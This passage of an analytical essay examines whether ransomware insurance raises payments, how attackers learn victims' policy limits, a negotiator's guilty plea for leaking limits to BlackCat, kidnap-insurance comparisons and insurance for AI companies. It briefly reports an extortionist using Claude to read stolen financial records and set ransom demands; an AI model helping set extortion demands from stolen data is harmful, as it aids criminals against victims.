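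The closest match is a firm that is short of cash and has one limit for every loss. In the earlier example, such a firm, with $1 million of its own and $2 million of cover, would pay with or without insurance, but it would pay $3 million with it and $1 million without it. The 2025 paper gives much the same explanation in words: cover for lost revenue offsets the incentive that ransom cover creates, so the firm is no more willing to pay, but both kinds of cover increase the amount it can afford.

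The resemblance is suggestive, but the Dutch data can't show that this happened. Both studies treat insurance as a yes-or-no variable, so they can't distinguish a policy with $5 million for lost business and $500,000 for ransoms from one with those amounts reversed, and the theory predicts opposite effects for the two. A proper test would need the limit on each clause, the cash the firm had available, the attacker's opening demand and whether the insurer reimbursed the ransom. Reimbursement matters because a firm can have a policy and still pay the ransom itself.

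The Dutch cases offer some support for Perdikakis's assumption that attackers keep their word. Of 119 victims who paid, more than eight in ten got a working decryption key promptly and faced no further demand on record. Three never received a key, 8 received keys that worked badly or arrived late, and at least 9 faced another demand after paying. In one of these cases, a company paid about €10,000, and the attackers then said this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery. The results are less reassuring about stolen data, because victims can't check that it has been deleted.

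### Who makes the decision

Payment records don't show the conversation in which a company decides to pay, so researchers have also asked people who were there. MacColl and colleagues interviewed their 65 experts between September 2021 and February 2022 and tested the themes in a workshop with 49 participants. Almost all the interviewees agreed that insurers do not tell victims to pay or to refuse. Even security specialists who blamed the insurance industry for the growth of ransomware agreed, which makes the claim more credible than if only insurers had made it.

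The best-known counterexample is Lake City in Florida. After hackers attacked the city government, a spokesperson told the news organisation ProPublica in 2019 that "our insurance company made the decision for us". But someone directly involved told MacColl and colleagues that the insurer attended none of the meetings where the decision was made. According to this person, the advice came from an outside lawyer, but so many people were on the call that the city's staff lost track of who was who. However, insurers often choose the lawyers and response firms, and MacColl and colleagues accept that those advisers may reflect the insurer's preferences.

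Many policies also reimburse a victim's payment only if the insurer consented in writing beforehand. Insurers say that they consent only as a last resort, but few policies define "last resort". In practice insurers mostly consent, except where a payment might break sanctions. One American broker had never seen an insurer object to a client's decision to pay.

Insurance can therefore encourage payment even if insurers are telling the truth about their advice. In the bargaining model, the insurer gives no advice, but its cover still changes what the firm will pay. An insurer that approves nearly every payment does not remove that effect, whatever it advises.

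The interviewees also described how insurance can hold payments down. Cover for lost business gives victims time, and a director of a ransomware recovery firm said victims become less likely to pay if they can put off the decision for even a few days. Some underwriters said demands had risen so far that medium-sized victims could find several weeks of downtime cheaper than the ransom. But a claims manager told the workshop that threats to publish stolen data, more than encryption, had recently been forcing clients to pay.

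MacColl and colleagues conclude that there is "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay, which is consistent with a modest difference. They also allow that insurance may have encouraged payment more in the past. One workshop participant described the market of a few years earlier as a "wild west" in which companies paid before trying anything else. The Dutch data are also thinnest for that period, with only 16 payments in 2019.

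Interviews are good evidence of how a policy affects the decision to pay and who advises the victim, but poor evidence of how often victims pay. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise, then asked them to suggest others. Thirty of the 65 worked in or around the insurance industry, and only seven spoke for organisations that might buy a policy. Even a response specialist who has seen hundreds of attacks has seen only the victims who called for help, and cannot compare them with similar uninsured victims who dealt with the attack alone.

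Cartwright and colleagues, whose interviewees were divided on whether the insured pay more often, appear to have used the same 65 interviews as MacColl and colleagues, along with data from the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey of organisations. Anna and Edward Cartwright co-authored both of these publications and both Dutch studies. The four publications therefore rest mainly on one set of interviews and one set of Dutch cases, analysed by an overlapping group of researchers, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among four separate teams.

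### What falling payment rates show

Coveware, a company that negotiates with hackers for victims, publishes figures on its clients' payments. MacColl and colleagues report that the share of its clients who paid fell from 76% in 2019 to 41% in 2022. The average payment rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures that Meurs and colleagues quote in their 2025 paper.

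These trends can have opposite effects on attackers' income. If 76 of 100 victims pay $100,000 each, attackers collect $7.6 million. If 41 pay an average of $200,000, attackers collect $8.2 million. A falling payment rate therefore doesn't show that ransomware has become less profitable.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put total ransom payments at $765 million in 2020, $766 million in 2021 and $457 million in 2022. It attributed the 2022 drop to more victims refusing to pay rather than to fewer attacks. In 2023 it traced a record $1.1 billion. The total depends on the number of attacks and the size of the victims as well as how often they pay, and gangs that are refused more often can target larger companies.

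The share of Coveware's clients who pay may also have fallen because victims now call a ransom negotiator earlier. In 2019 a company might have called one only once it was ready to pay. If more victims now call as soon as they find the attack, perhaps because their insurer provides the service, the share who pay will fall even if every company makes the same decision as before. The Dutch cases, most of which came from the police, show no steady decline. The share of victims who paid was 19% in 2019, 35% in 2020, 28% in 2021 and 27% in 2022.

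Better backups and police action probably explain some of the fall too. MacColl and colleagues mention both, along with the war in Ukraine. They also credit insurers and reputable response firms with helping more victims recover without paying. If they are right, the spread of insurance has not stopped payment rates from falling. But insured victims might still pay more often than similar uninsured ones, even if both groups now pay less often. Ruling that out would require payment rates over time for each group, and Coveware's overall rate doesn't separate them.

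Insurers' claims records have the opposite gap, because they include no uninsured victims. Coalition, a cyber insurer, had an average ransomware claim of $292,000 in 2024, according to Meurs and colleagues. That is about a quarter of the average payment Coveware reported for mid-2025, but a claim can include recovery costs and lost business, and can come from a victim that refused to pay, while Coveware's average covers only clients who paid. Claims files would still be the best place to find what the Dutch records lack: how much cover each victim had for paying a ransom and for refusing to pay, what the attackers first asked for, and which clause the insurer paid under.

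## Whether attackers seek out insured victims

If a policy makes a victim's payment 2.8 times as large, a gang would gain by attacking only insured firms, but it would have to know who was insured before breaking in, and few firms advertise their cover. It is much easier to break in wherever security is weak, look for a policy among the stolen files and set the demand by it. People often confuse choosing victims for their insurance with setting the demand after finding a policy. The first would make a firm more likely to be attacked once it bought insurance, while the second would change only the ransom it faced.

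### Choosing victims by their insurance

The plainest evidence that attackers seek out insured victims is an interview with one of them, *I scrounged through the trash heaps ... now I'm a millionaire*. In March 2021, Smilyanets spoke to a representative of REvil, a gang that supplied ransomware to affiliates, who called himself "Unknown". Asked whether his operators targeted organisations with cyber insurance, he said they were "one of the tastiest morsels". He liked the idea of hacking an insurer to get its customer list, then attacking those customers and finally the insurer itself.

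He was probably in a position to know. Krebs on Security's *Germany Doxes “UNKN,” Head of RU Ransomware Gangs REvil, GandCrab* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Germany named the man behind the alias as the head of REvil. But he also had reason to boast, since he told Smilyanets that interviews like this one helped the gang's brand. He also told Smilyanets that one affiliate had access to a ballistic missile launch system, and The Record, which published the interview, could not verify his assertions. Hackers did attack an insurer, CNA, in the year of the interview, but that doesn't show that anyone went on to attack its customers.

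Gangs might also learn who is insured from firms' own public statements. Cong, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes*, tested this with a list of 2,690 attacks that 43 gangs had disclosed between May 2019 and July 2021. Only seven of the victims had made their cyber insurance public, whereas 13.6% had disclosed an earlier security breach. (The paper gives the seven as less than 0.1%, but seven in 2,690 is nearly 0.3%.) Gangs therefore can't have found many of these victims through public statements about insurance. Such statements could still make a firm more likely to be attacked, however. If only one firm in 1,000 disclosed its cover, chance alone would put about three on the list, and seven would suggest that gangs preferred such firms. The list also probably leaves out victims who paid, the ones a gang seeking insurance money would most want.

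Survey figures seem to be clearer evidence of targeting. Barracuda, an IT security company, surveyed organisations in the United States, Australia, India and Europe in December 2022. Of those with cyber insurance, 77% reported at least one successful ransomware attack, compared with 65% of those without. Barracuda wrote that this "could mean" criminals were more likely to target insured organisations. Riskinfo's *Firms With Cyber Insurance Attacked More Often* (2023) repeated the hedge in its text but not its headline.

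The same gap can appear even when attackers ignore insurance. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms are insured in January and that hackers successfully attack 72% of each group during the year, or 360 firms in each. In response, 100 of the uninsured victims then buy a policy. A survey in December would find that 460 of the 600 insured firms (77%) and 260 of the 400 uninsured firms (65%) had been victims, the same percentages Barracuda reported.

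Sophos, another security company, found a similar gap in *Cyber Insurance 2022* (2022). Of the organisations hit by ransomware in the past year, 89% had insurance against it, a much higher share than among those that had not been hit. Sophos concluded that being attacked drives firms to buy insurance. Size could also produce a gap, because larger organisations buy more insurance and have more employees who might open a malicious email.

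The Dutch records can't show whether attackers seek out insured organisations because they include only victims. About a fifth of the victims whose insurance status is known were insured. That would suggest targeting only if clearly fewer than a fifth of similar Dutch organisations had insurance.

### Comparing firms before and after they buy

Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026) addresses the timing problem that undermines the surveys. Marsh, an insurance broker, carried out the study with the University of St. Gallen's Institute of Insurance Economics. The researchers used more than a decade of Marsh's records of the policies its clients bought and the incidents they suffered. They included only clients with revenue under $1 billion. Some of these never bought cyber insurance, and others bought it during the period.

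They first grouped firms whose ransomware risk had followed similar trends before any of them bought cover. They then aligned the buyers by date of purchase, so that the second year after purchase meant 2018 for a firm that bought in 2016 and 2022 for one that bought in 2020. For each year before and after purchase, they estimated how much the chance of an attack differed between buyers and non-buyers. They controlled for calendar year, revenue, number of employees, industry and location.

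Buyers and non-buyers had the same risk before the purchase, which suggests that the comparison is fair. If attackers prefer insured firms, buyers' risk should rise above non-buyers' after the purchase. Marsh found no evidence that it did. If an attack frightens a firm into buying a policy, Marsh's comparison places that attack before the purchase, whereas Barracuda's survey could count it as an attack on an insured firm.

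How much this rules out depends on how precise the estimates are. Marsh calculated a 95% confidence interval for each year, which is a range built to contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the range included zero, Marsh concluded that there was no significant difference. But a range that includes zero can also include a large effect. Marsh shows the ranges only on a chart, with a scale from a 5% fall to a 15% rise, and doesn't give their values or the number of firms.

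Suppose that two firms in 100 suffer a ransomware attack each year, and that attackers' interest in insurance raises this to three in 100 for buyers. That 50% increase would matter to any firm, but it would appear on Marsh's chart as a rise of only one percentage point. A simple comparison of one year's attacks would need about 3,800 insured and 3,800 uninsured firms to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Marsh may well have had enough clients over a decade, but nobody outside the company can check. Marsh concludes that buying cyber insurance "does not increase ransomware risk", which is a stronger claim than "no evidence" of an increase.

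Three features of the data could also distort the result, and they don't all push the same way:

- Marsh assumed that its clients used no other broker. A client that bought cyber insurance elsewhere would count as uninsured, which would blur the difference between the groups.
- Insurers often demand better security before they sell a policy. If attackers tried harder to get into insured firms but succeeded less often, the two effects could cancel out. A firm deciding whether to buy cares only about the net result, but someone who wants to know what attackers are looking for needs the two effects separately.
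- A firm with a cyber policy has a reason to report a ransomware attack to its broker, and a firm without one has much less. This would make buyers look more at risk than they are, so finding no rise despite it counts in Marsh's favour.

Marsh earns money when firms buy insurance, and the paper's title makes its purpose clear. Marsh would have had little reason to publish the opposite finding. The university's involvement offers some reassurance about the method, though the data belong to Marsh. Even so, a gang working through insurers' customer lists on a large scale should have caused a visible jump in attacks after firms bought insurance, and Marsh's evidence deserves more weight than the surveys or a gang leader's boast.

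It also fits Cong and colleagues' account, in which attackers prefer a few routine ways of getting in, such as deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known software flaws. An attacker using these methods learns which firms are easy to enter but nothing about their insurance.

### Reading the policy once inside

The evidence for the second claim is better. Cong and colleagues write that gangs often know their victims' financial health and whether they have cyber insurance, and charge accordingly. The paper draws on more than 700 ransom negotiations, but a footnote attributes this point to conversations with crisis-management experts. Perdikakis credits the journal version, Cong, Harvey and colleagues (2025), with the more specific finding that more sophisticated groups scan a victim's network for insurance policies before naming a price. The 2023 paper also warns victims against revealing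 that they are insured, because doing so often raises the ransom.

Insurance is only one factor attackers use to set their demands. Cong and colleagues describe a gang based in China that charges by the number of computers, at $3,000 each for a victim with fewer than ten and $750 each for one with 100 to 499. A firm with 400 computers would face a demand of $300,000 whether or not it was insured. "Unknown" illustrated his own pricing with a $1 million demand on a company with $1 billion in revenue. Attackers can find a victim's revenue without seeing its insurance policy, and they may learn little from the policy that they couldn't guess from the accounts.

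Some ransomware gangs have asked victims whether they are insured. In late 2022 the security company Varonis found a new version of the HardBit ransomware, with a note urging victims to disclose anonymously whether they had insurance and on what terms. SC Media quotes the note's argument that this would benefit both the victim and the hackers at the insurer's expense. SecurityWeek's *HardBit Ransomware Offers to Set Ransom Based on Victim's Cyberinsurance* reports that the hackers say they don't want to demand more than the victim can recover, but also don't want a low offer from the insurer's representatives.

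If HardBit had to ask victims for their insurance limits, it had not found their policies. The gang had no site for publishing stolen data and may not have been reading its victims' files. Its offer to keep ransoms within the limits could also help only some victims. A firm with a $200,000 limit on ransoms might gain by disclosing it if the hackers were about to ask for $1 million, but a firm with a $5 million limit would gain nothing. If all the firms with small limits disclosed them, the hackers could take silence as a sign of a large limit. They would still have trouble checking whether an answer was true unless the victim sent the policy itself.

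### A negotiator who sold his clients' limits

The strongest evidence that attackers want to know victims' policy limits is that one gang paid for them. Angelo Martino negotiated ransoms for DigitalMint, an American company that victims hired to deal with hackers, so he knew each client's insurance details and negotiating strategy. From April 2023 he secretly passed this information to the BlackCat gang in return for a share of the ransoms. He admitted this in April 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Factual Proffer* (2026), a statement of the facts he agreed the government could prove. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* confirms that the information included the victims' policy limits and that BlackCat paid him for it.

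Five of his clients paid ransoms in 2023:

| Client | Ransom paid |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $26.8 million |
| Financial services company | $25.7 million |
| Hospitality company | $16.5 million |
| Retailer | $6.1 million |
| Medical company | $213,000 |

The proffer gives the most detail on the hospitality company's negotiation. Martino told the BlackCat actor to search the stolen data for insurance information. He said the insurer was approving only small amounts and that the actor should "keep denying our offers" until Martino found out the most the insurer would pay. Then, in the chat his client could see, he wrote that paying $17 million would put the company out of business and that it could offer $1 million. The actor answered as instructed, telling the company to contact its insurer because "we know how much you can pay". Martino later told the actor privately that the client wanted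 to keep raising its offer but the insurer was in the way. The company paid about $16.5 million.

The insurer's reluctance to approve more had kept the ransom down, and so had the attacker's uncertainty about how much the insurer would approve. Martino removed that uncertainty, and the attacker could then wait. The stolen files evidently didn't give BlackCat all it needed, since it already had them and still paid an insider. Martino's instructions also refer to the actor having mentioned the policy before, so the gang may already have known that the company was insured, but it didn't know what figure the insurer would accept.

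The case doesn't show how much the leaks added to the ransoms. The proffer omits the opening demands for these five clients and the share of the $75 million that insurers reimbursed. The nonprofit that paid $26.8 million presumably had a great deal to lose even without the leaks. A corrupt negotiator also isn't representative of the trade. DigitalMint said it knew nothing of his crimes and had dismissed him when it learned of the investigation, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

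Martino also carried out attacks himself, with a DigitalMint colleague, Kevin Martin, and Ryan Goldberg, who worked for another response company. They used BlackCat's software against five more American firms. Few criminals can have known more about which companies have insurance and what it covers, yet only one of the five firms paid, about $1.3 million. The other four refused, including a doctor's office that faced a demand for $5 million. The proffer doesn't explain how the three men chose their victims, but their results don't look like those of attackers who targeted well-insured companies. Martin and Goldberg each received four years in prison, and Martino received 70 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

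### When reading stolen files becomes cheap

A gang can copy a company's files in hours, as DarkSide did at Colonial, but someone then has to interpret them. A keyword search may find the insurance policy, but it takes a competent reader, often working in a foreign language, to work out how much it pays for a ransom and for lost business, and how much cash the company has in the bank. AI models that read documents remove much of that work. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that an extortionist had used Claude to read victims' stolen financial records and set his demands.

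The saving matters most for small victims. Suppose that studying a victim's files costs $2,500 of a skilled person's time and lets the attacker charge 20% more, and that a quarter of victims pay. The work is then profitable on average only if the ransom would otherwise exceed $50,000. The median payment in the Dutch records was €35,000, so the work wouldn't have been worth doing for most paying victims. If the cost falls to $25, the threshold falls to $500, and the attacker can profitably set an individual ransom for nearly every victim.

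Whether this raises ransoms depends on the policy the attacker finds. By Perdikakis's reasoning, a policy that pays mainly when the victim refuses to pay the ransom should lower the demand. Now that reading stolen files takes little effort, firms are also less protected by attackers not bothering to look. Firms that keep the policy off their networks are better protected, but their accounts and their emails with a broker may still reveal a good deal about it.

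Software that makes it easy to search networks for insurance policies could also lead attackers to choose insured victims. Many attackers get into more networks than they have time to extort. Suppose a gang has access to 100 firms, a fifth of them insured, and can handle ten. If it chose at random, it would get about two insured firms and eight uninsured ones. If insured victims pay 2.8 times as much and are equally likely to pay, ten insured firms would bring in about twice as much as the random ten. By searching all 100 networks for policies, the gang could pick out the insured firms without an insurer's customer list. Attacks on insured firms would then rise. Marsh looked for such a rise, but its records mostly predate these tools. If the same software lets the gang extort all 100 firms, however, it has no reason to leave out the uninsured ones.

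Software that reads stolen files still can't supply all the information Martino sold. A policy states the most an insurer has promised to pay, but the insurer may approve much less. The hospitality company's own negotiator told BlackCat that the insurer was approving only small amounts.

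## Whether insurers make victims safer and negotiations tougher

The hospitality company's insurer approved only small offers, but insurers can do much more to offset the incentives their cover creates. Before selling a policy, they can insist on better security, so that fewer attacks succeed. After an attack, they can send specialists to restore the victim's systems, so that the victim loses less by refusing to pay. They can also run the negotiation to keep the attacker's earnings as low as possible. Kidnap insurers have worked this way for decades.

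### How kidnap insurance works

Kidnap insurance reimburses the ransom when criminals seize a policyholder's employee or relative. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London who did research among the underwriters and negotiators at Lloyd's. According to her *Held to ransom* (2019), insurers profit from this cover only if kidnaps are rare and settlements are cheap and peaceful.

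Insurers therefore begin with prevention. Their security consultants recommend hotels, taxi companies and guards. Where the state is weak, some of this advice sends business to people who hold local power and could otherwise do the kidnapping themselves. These people earn more from steady trade than from an occasional ransom, and if they break the bargain, the consultants can move several companies elsewhere. Insurance reduces kidnapping partly by sending money to potential kidnappers as long as they leave people alone.

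If a kidnap does happen, the insurer supplies an experienced consultant. According to Shortland's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016), the consultant checks that the caller has a living hostage, plans the negotiation, steadies the family and arranges delivery of the money.

Negotiators compare the bargaining to wringing a towel dry, because the kidnappers keep pressing until the extra money they can get no longer covers the cost of holding the hostage. Suppose that cost is $2,000 a week, and the family finds $8,000 in the first week, $3,000 in the second and $1,000 in the third. The gang loses $1,000 in the third week, so it has good reason to settle. The family must never raise its offer in response to a threat, because the kidnappers would then threaten more. Someone relatively poor handles the negotiation, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary. Employers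 don't tell their staff about the policy, so a hostage can't reveal it.

The final ransom should leave the gang no profit, so that nobody else takes up kidnapping. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for about $10,000. Shortland reports that most criminal kidnaps end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that about 98% of insured victims come home safely.

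Slow bargaining is hard on the victim's family and employer, and most of the benefit goes to future victims. Each insurer is therefore tempted to pay quickly. Suppose an extra $50,000 would end a kidnap a month early and save the customer $80,000, but news of the payment would add $10,000 to each of the next 20 ransoms. An insurer with a twentieth of the market would cover only one of those increases. It and its customer would gain $20,000 between them, while those paying the other 19 ransoms would lose $190,000.

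Insurers can't use an ordinary contract to stop rivals from overpaying, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a breach. They rely instead on the structure of the market. About 20 firms, called syndicates, compete at Lloyd's, and all kidnap insurance passes through Lloyd's directly or as reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Lloyd's can exclude a syndicate that breaks the negotiating rules. Newcomers elsewhere struggle to price this insurance because victims keep quiet about what they paid. Shortland's paper *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* treats this cooperation as necessary for controlling ransoms.

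Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out that high ransoms for uninsured hostages make it harder for insurers to hold down other ransoms. The law also bars insurers from paying groups that governments have designated as terrorists. Governments handle those cases, often paying millions of dollars, and Shortland takes the contrast as evidence of the insurers' skill. It is only partial evidence, because terrorists often want prisoners freed or policies changed as well as money, and they know that a state can always find more cash. The 98% recovery rate can't show whether insurance attracts kidnappers in the first place. Trout mentions anecdotal evidence that kidnapping fell in some places that banned kidnap insurance.

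### Why cyber insurers did not copy it

Some Lloyd's insurers tried the same method with hackers, selling cyber cover as an extension to kidnap policies and giving the cases to their usual negotiators. In the United States, policies centred on liability for leaked data dominated the market instead. Their buyers wanted lawyers in charge and breaches resolved quickly and quietly, because long negotiations made lawsuits more likely.

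Haggling also seemed pointless while ransoms were small. In 2016 the Lansing Board of Water and Light, a public utility in Michigan, paid hackers $25,000, but the whole response and recovery cost $2.4 million. In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland recalls that insurers paid such ransoms without question to keep businesses running, and demands then kept growing. She thinks insurance also taught hackers to return usable data, since they had to do so to keep getting paid. Each payment made sense for the victim and its insurer, but no institution like Lloyd's took into account the harm to future victims.

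*Insurance as Crime Governance* compares the two markets, drawing on a workshop of 25 underwriters, brokers, security advisers and negotiators from both. Shortland wrote it with two colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

| | Kidnap insurance | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing attacks | Insurers make targets harder to seize, and claims fall | No agreed minimum standards, so clients make their own security decisions |
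| Limiting the harm | Kidnappers have reason to spare hostages, and employers meet their duty of care, which prevents lawsuits | No agreed standards for containing an attack |
| Negotiating | Insurers take control and reward good practice | No agreement on good practice, and no tactics that reliably lower ransoms, least of all for stolen data |
| Competing | Insurers don't undercut one another on terms that keep the market stable | Self-interest prevails in a growing, crowded market |

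The participants agreed that the kidnap rules could not be a model for ransomware. One reason is that delay in a ransomware case hurts the victim rather than the attacker. A kidnapper has to feed and guard a hostage, but a hacker can keep a decryption key for nothing while the victim's losses mount. A firm losing $200,000 a day would lose $2 million by haggling for ten days to cut the ransom by $1 million.

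Insurance is also harder to keep secret from a hacker than from a kidnapper. A hostage who was never told about a policy can't disclose it, but a hacker may have a copy. A kidnapping ends when the hostage is returned, whereas a hacker's promise to delete stolen data doesn't guarantee that the threat is over.

Cyber insurers still have some power over negotiations, because they choose many of the firms that conduct them. MacColl and colleagues argue that insurers could reward response firms that treat payment as a last resort. But they found no clearly defined negotiating rules for judging those firms, and little sharing of lessons between cases. Without such rules, it is up to each insurer to maintain ransom discipline, the shared practice of keeping ransoms rare, slow and low. A dishonest negotiator like Martino can defeat even a cautious insurer's efforts. Kidnap insurers depend just as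 heavily on their consultants' honesty, so a small market where everyone knows the negotiators is an advantage.

### What insurers require before an attack

Cyber insurers long left prevention to their customers. In the early 2000s some carried out detailed security assessments, but customers found them intrusive and the insurers couldn't show that the assessments were worth the cost. Insurers focused instead on responding to breaches. They kept the business profitable, whether or not customers became more secure, by setting low coverage limits and repricing policies every year.

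Ransomware upset that arrangement. Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums, according to law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed, mainly in Britain, based on the views of 96 people in insurance, security, negotiation, policy and law enforcement. Those views apparently came from the same interviews and workshop that MacColl and colleagues used.

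Insurers offered fewer policies and pressed customers to have secure backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. Mott and colleagues conclude that this raised security standards. But some organisations could not buy a useful policy because of their industry, however good their security was, so they lost access to insurers' response teams as well as payouts. The tightening may not have affected the smallest customers.

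Insurers had this leverage because cover was scarce. They can insist on conditions when customers have nowhere else to go, but if they start competing for business again, a broker can find one that sets fewer conditions. Lloyd's can prevent that in kidnap insurance, but no one can in cyber insurance.

Backups may be the condition that matters most. Yin, Sarabi and Liu (2023), in *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, model a firm that can spend money both on keeping attackers out and on backups. If an attacker gets in, he demands a ransom R. The firm can pay at once or first try to restore its data, which costs C in delay and fails with probability ε. If it fails, the firm pays R as well. Leaving aside its dislike of risk, the firm pays at once if

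R ≤ C + εR, or R ≤ C / (1 − ε)

Suppose the data are worth $5 million and trying to restore them costs $1 million. If the backups fail one time in five, the firm will pay at most $1.25 million without first trying to restore. The attacker does best to demand that much, because a demand for $5 million would succeed only if the backups failed and would bring him $1 million on average. If the backups fail nine times in ten, the same formula gives a limit of $10 million, which is more than the data are worth, so he can demand the full $5 million. Good backups therefore lower the ransom by $3.75 million, even though the firm never uses them.

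Yin and colleagues then add an insurer that covers every loss and lowers the premium by almost the full cost of the firm's precautions. The firm spends somewhat less on keeping attackers out and almost nothing on backups. The attacker earns more, the insurer profits from the firm's aversion to risk, and the firm is no better off than without insurance.

The model probably exaggerates how readily firms would drop their backups. Yin and colleagues treat the ransom as fixed once the insurer enters, so backups can no longer lower it, and a firm that plans to pay immediately has little use for them. They also leave out contract terms that require backups. But a real attacker who found no backups would raise the demand, so the model may understate what attackers gain. Either way, an insurer has more reason to test a customer's backups than to trust the customer's account of them.

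There is little evidence that the required controls have reduced losses. Dutch victims with good backups paid less often, but that doesn't show that insurers' demands led anyone to install them. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often don't know which controls work best, even from their own claims. The lawyers insurers supply to oversee an investigation may not want a record of which safeguards were missing, because the victim's opponents could use it in court.

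Insurers have recently gained better information about their customers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and that they broadly agree on requiring a few controls. He also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, but profit is poor evidence of safety. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $80 million in claims could double its premiums, pay out the same $80 million, and become much more profitable without preventing any attacks.

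### The dispute over AI companies

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to fail with AI for the same reasons they failed with cybersecurity. If courts or legislators make AI companies liable for more harm, the companies will buy insurance, and their insurers will help decide which safeguards they need. But insurers will have few records to learn from, since the law doesn't require companies to report many AI incidents, and a victim may never discover that a hacker used AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they add that most cyber insurers base premiums on a customer's revenue and industry because they can't judge its security. An AI company charged the same way wouldn't lower its premium by becoming safer.

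*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, similarly complains that insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist.

One of the figures Schwarcz and Wolff use also supports the view that insurers can make victims safer. In a 2025 IBM study, 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. An insurer could insist on access controls without a sophisticated theory of AI risk. To know how much that would help, it would also need to know what share of the companies without a breach lacked them.

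Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that AI companies already have weak incentives to be careful. They are racing for a huge market, they share much of the benefit of any safety research they pay for with competitors, and a company that causes a disaster may go bankrupt before it has paid its victims. Insurance can make a careful company careless, but it has less scope to do so if the company is already taking too little care. An insurer could even improve safety. Trout compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole street and so gains more than the owner does from fireproofing one house, because the fire is also less likely to spread to the others.

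Trout accepts that insurers may price individual companies badly. He argues that even crude premiums would rise with the scale of a company's activity and make it pay now for harm it might cause later. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though he completed his research before joining. Weil (2026), a law professor who argues for compulsory liability insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, adds that an insurer, unlike an auditor hired by the developer, risks its own capital on its judgement of the developer.

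His longer 2025 study sets out when insurers reduce harm by more than their cover increases it. Insurers try harder to prevent harm when they have a few large customers rather than many small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. They also try harder when one disaster could ruin them, because they can't afford to underprice policies and learn the risk from claims. Clear, strict liability helps, because insurers then gain less by spending on lawyers and more by preventing harm. Specialist insurers, especially mutuals owned by their policyholders, do better than general ones.

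The study's short passage on third-party moral hazard is its least encouraging. Trout writes that insurers face "significant additional hurdles" with intentional misuse and crime. Better security at one company can send attackers to another, so insurers have to coordinate, and he says cyber insurers have struggled to do so.

Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case on deliberate attacks. Their main objection is that past losses are a poor guide when opponents change tactics, and this applies to attackers more than to any other source of harm. Trout replied in 2026 that this problem will be smaller for AI risk than for cyber risk. That may be true of AI losses as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection for losses caused by thieves and extortionists. His best examples are brick houses, airbags, factory machinery and nuclear reactors, where the hazards don't adapt to the safeguards. Airbags,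 for instance, work just as well after every driver has one.

His point about distorted incentives does carry over. If someone steals an AI model and uses it for fraud, many of the victims will be strangers to its developer, so the developer has too little reason to guard the model even without insurance. An insurer that had to compensate those strangers would have a reason to demand better security. This argument applies to liability cover and doesn't support ransom cover.

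The kidnap insurance market is a better precedent for dealing with criminals than any of Trout's accident cases, and it succeeded more through collective rules than through accurate prices. Trout recommends that AI companies form a mutual to insure one another against catastrophes. If the mutual also covered extortion, it could set one negotiating policy for all members, and it would bear the cost of any ransom that encouraged the next attack on them. Unlike kidnap insurers, though, it could not hide from attackers which companies were insured, only the terms of their cover.

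## Which AI losses insurance covers in 2026, and who receives the money

Most insurers do not state in their policies whether they cover losses that involve AI. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute, spent much of 2026 reading the policy wording that insurers file with state regulators, along with databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises their September report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which found that some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, but the largest group does neither. RAND could identify that group only by elimination, and an insurer may exclude AI from one kind of policy while covering it in another.

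Insurers call cover for a risk that a policy neither mentions nor excludes "silent cover." Suppose a shop's liability policy pays for injuries the shop causes through negligence. The shop's chatbot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes injure him. Nothing in the policy excludes chatbots, so the shop can reasonably expect its insurer to pay. But the insurer never priced that risk and may look for a reason to refuse.

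Which policy might pay also depends on how a lawyer describes the loss. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), investors who sue because a company exaggerated its AI may have a claim under directors' and officers' insurance, which covers lawsuits against managers. A privacy claim over biometric technology could fall under a cyber policy, a general liability policy, or technology errors-and-omissions cover, which pays clients harmed by faulty software or services. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a payment fraud using a deepfake (a faked video or voice), a data breach, a defective output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that they didn't say which.

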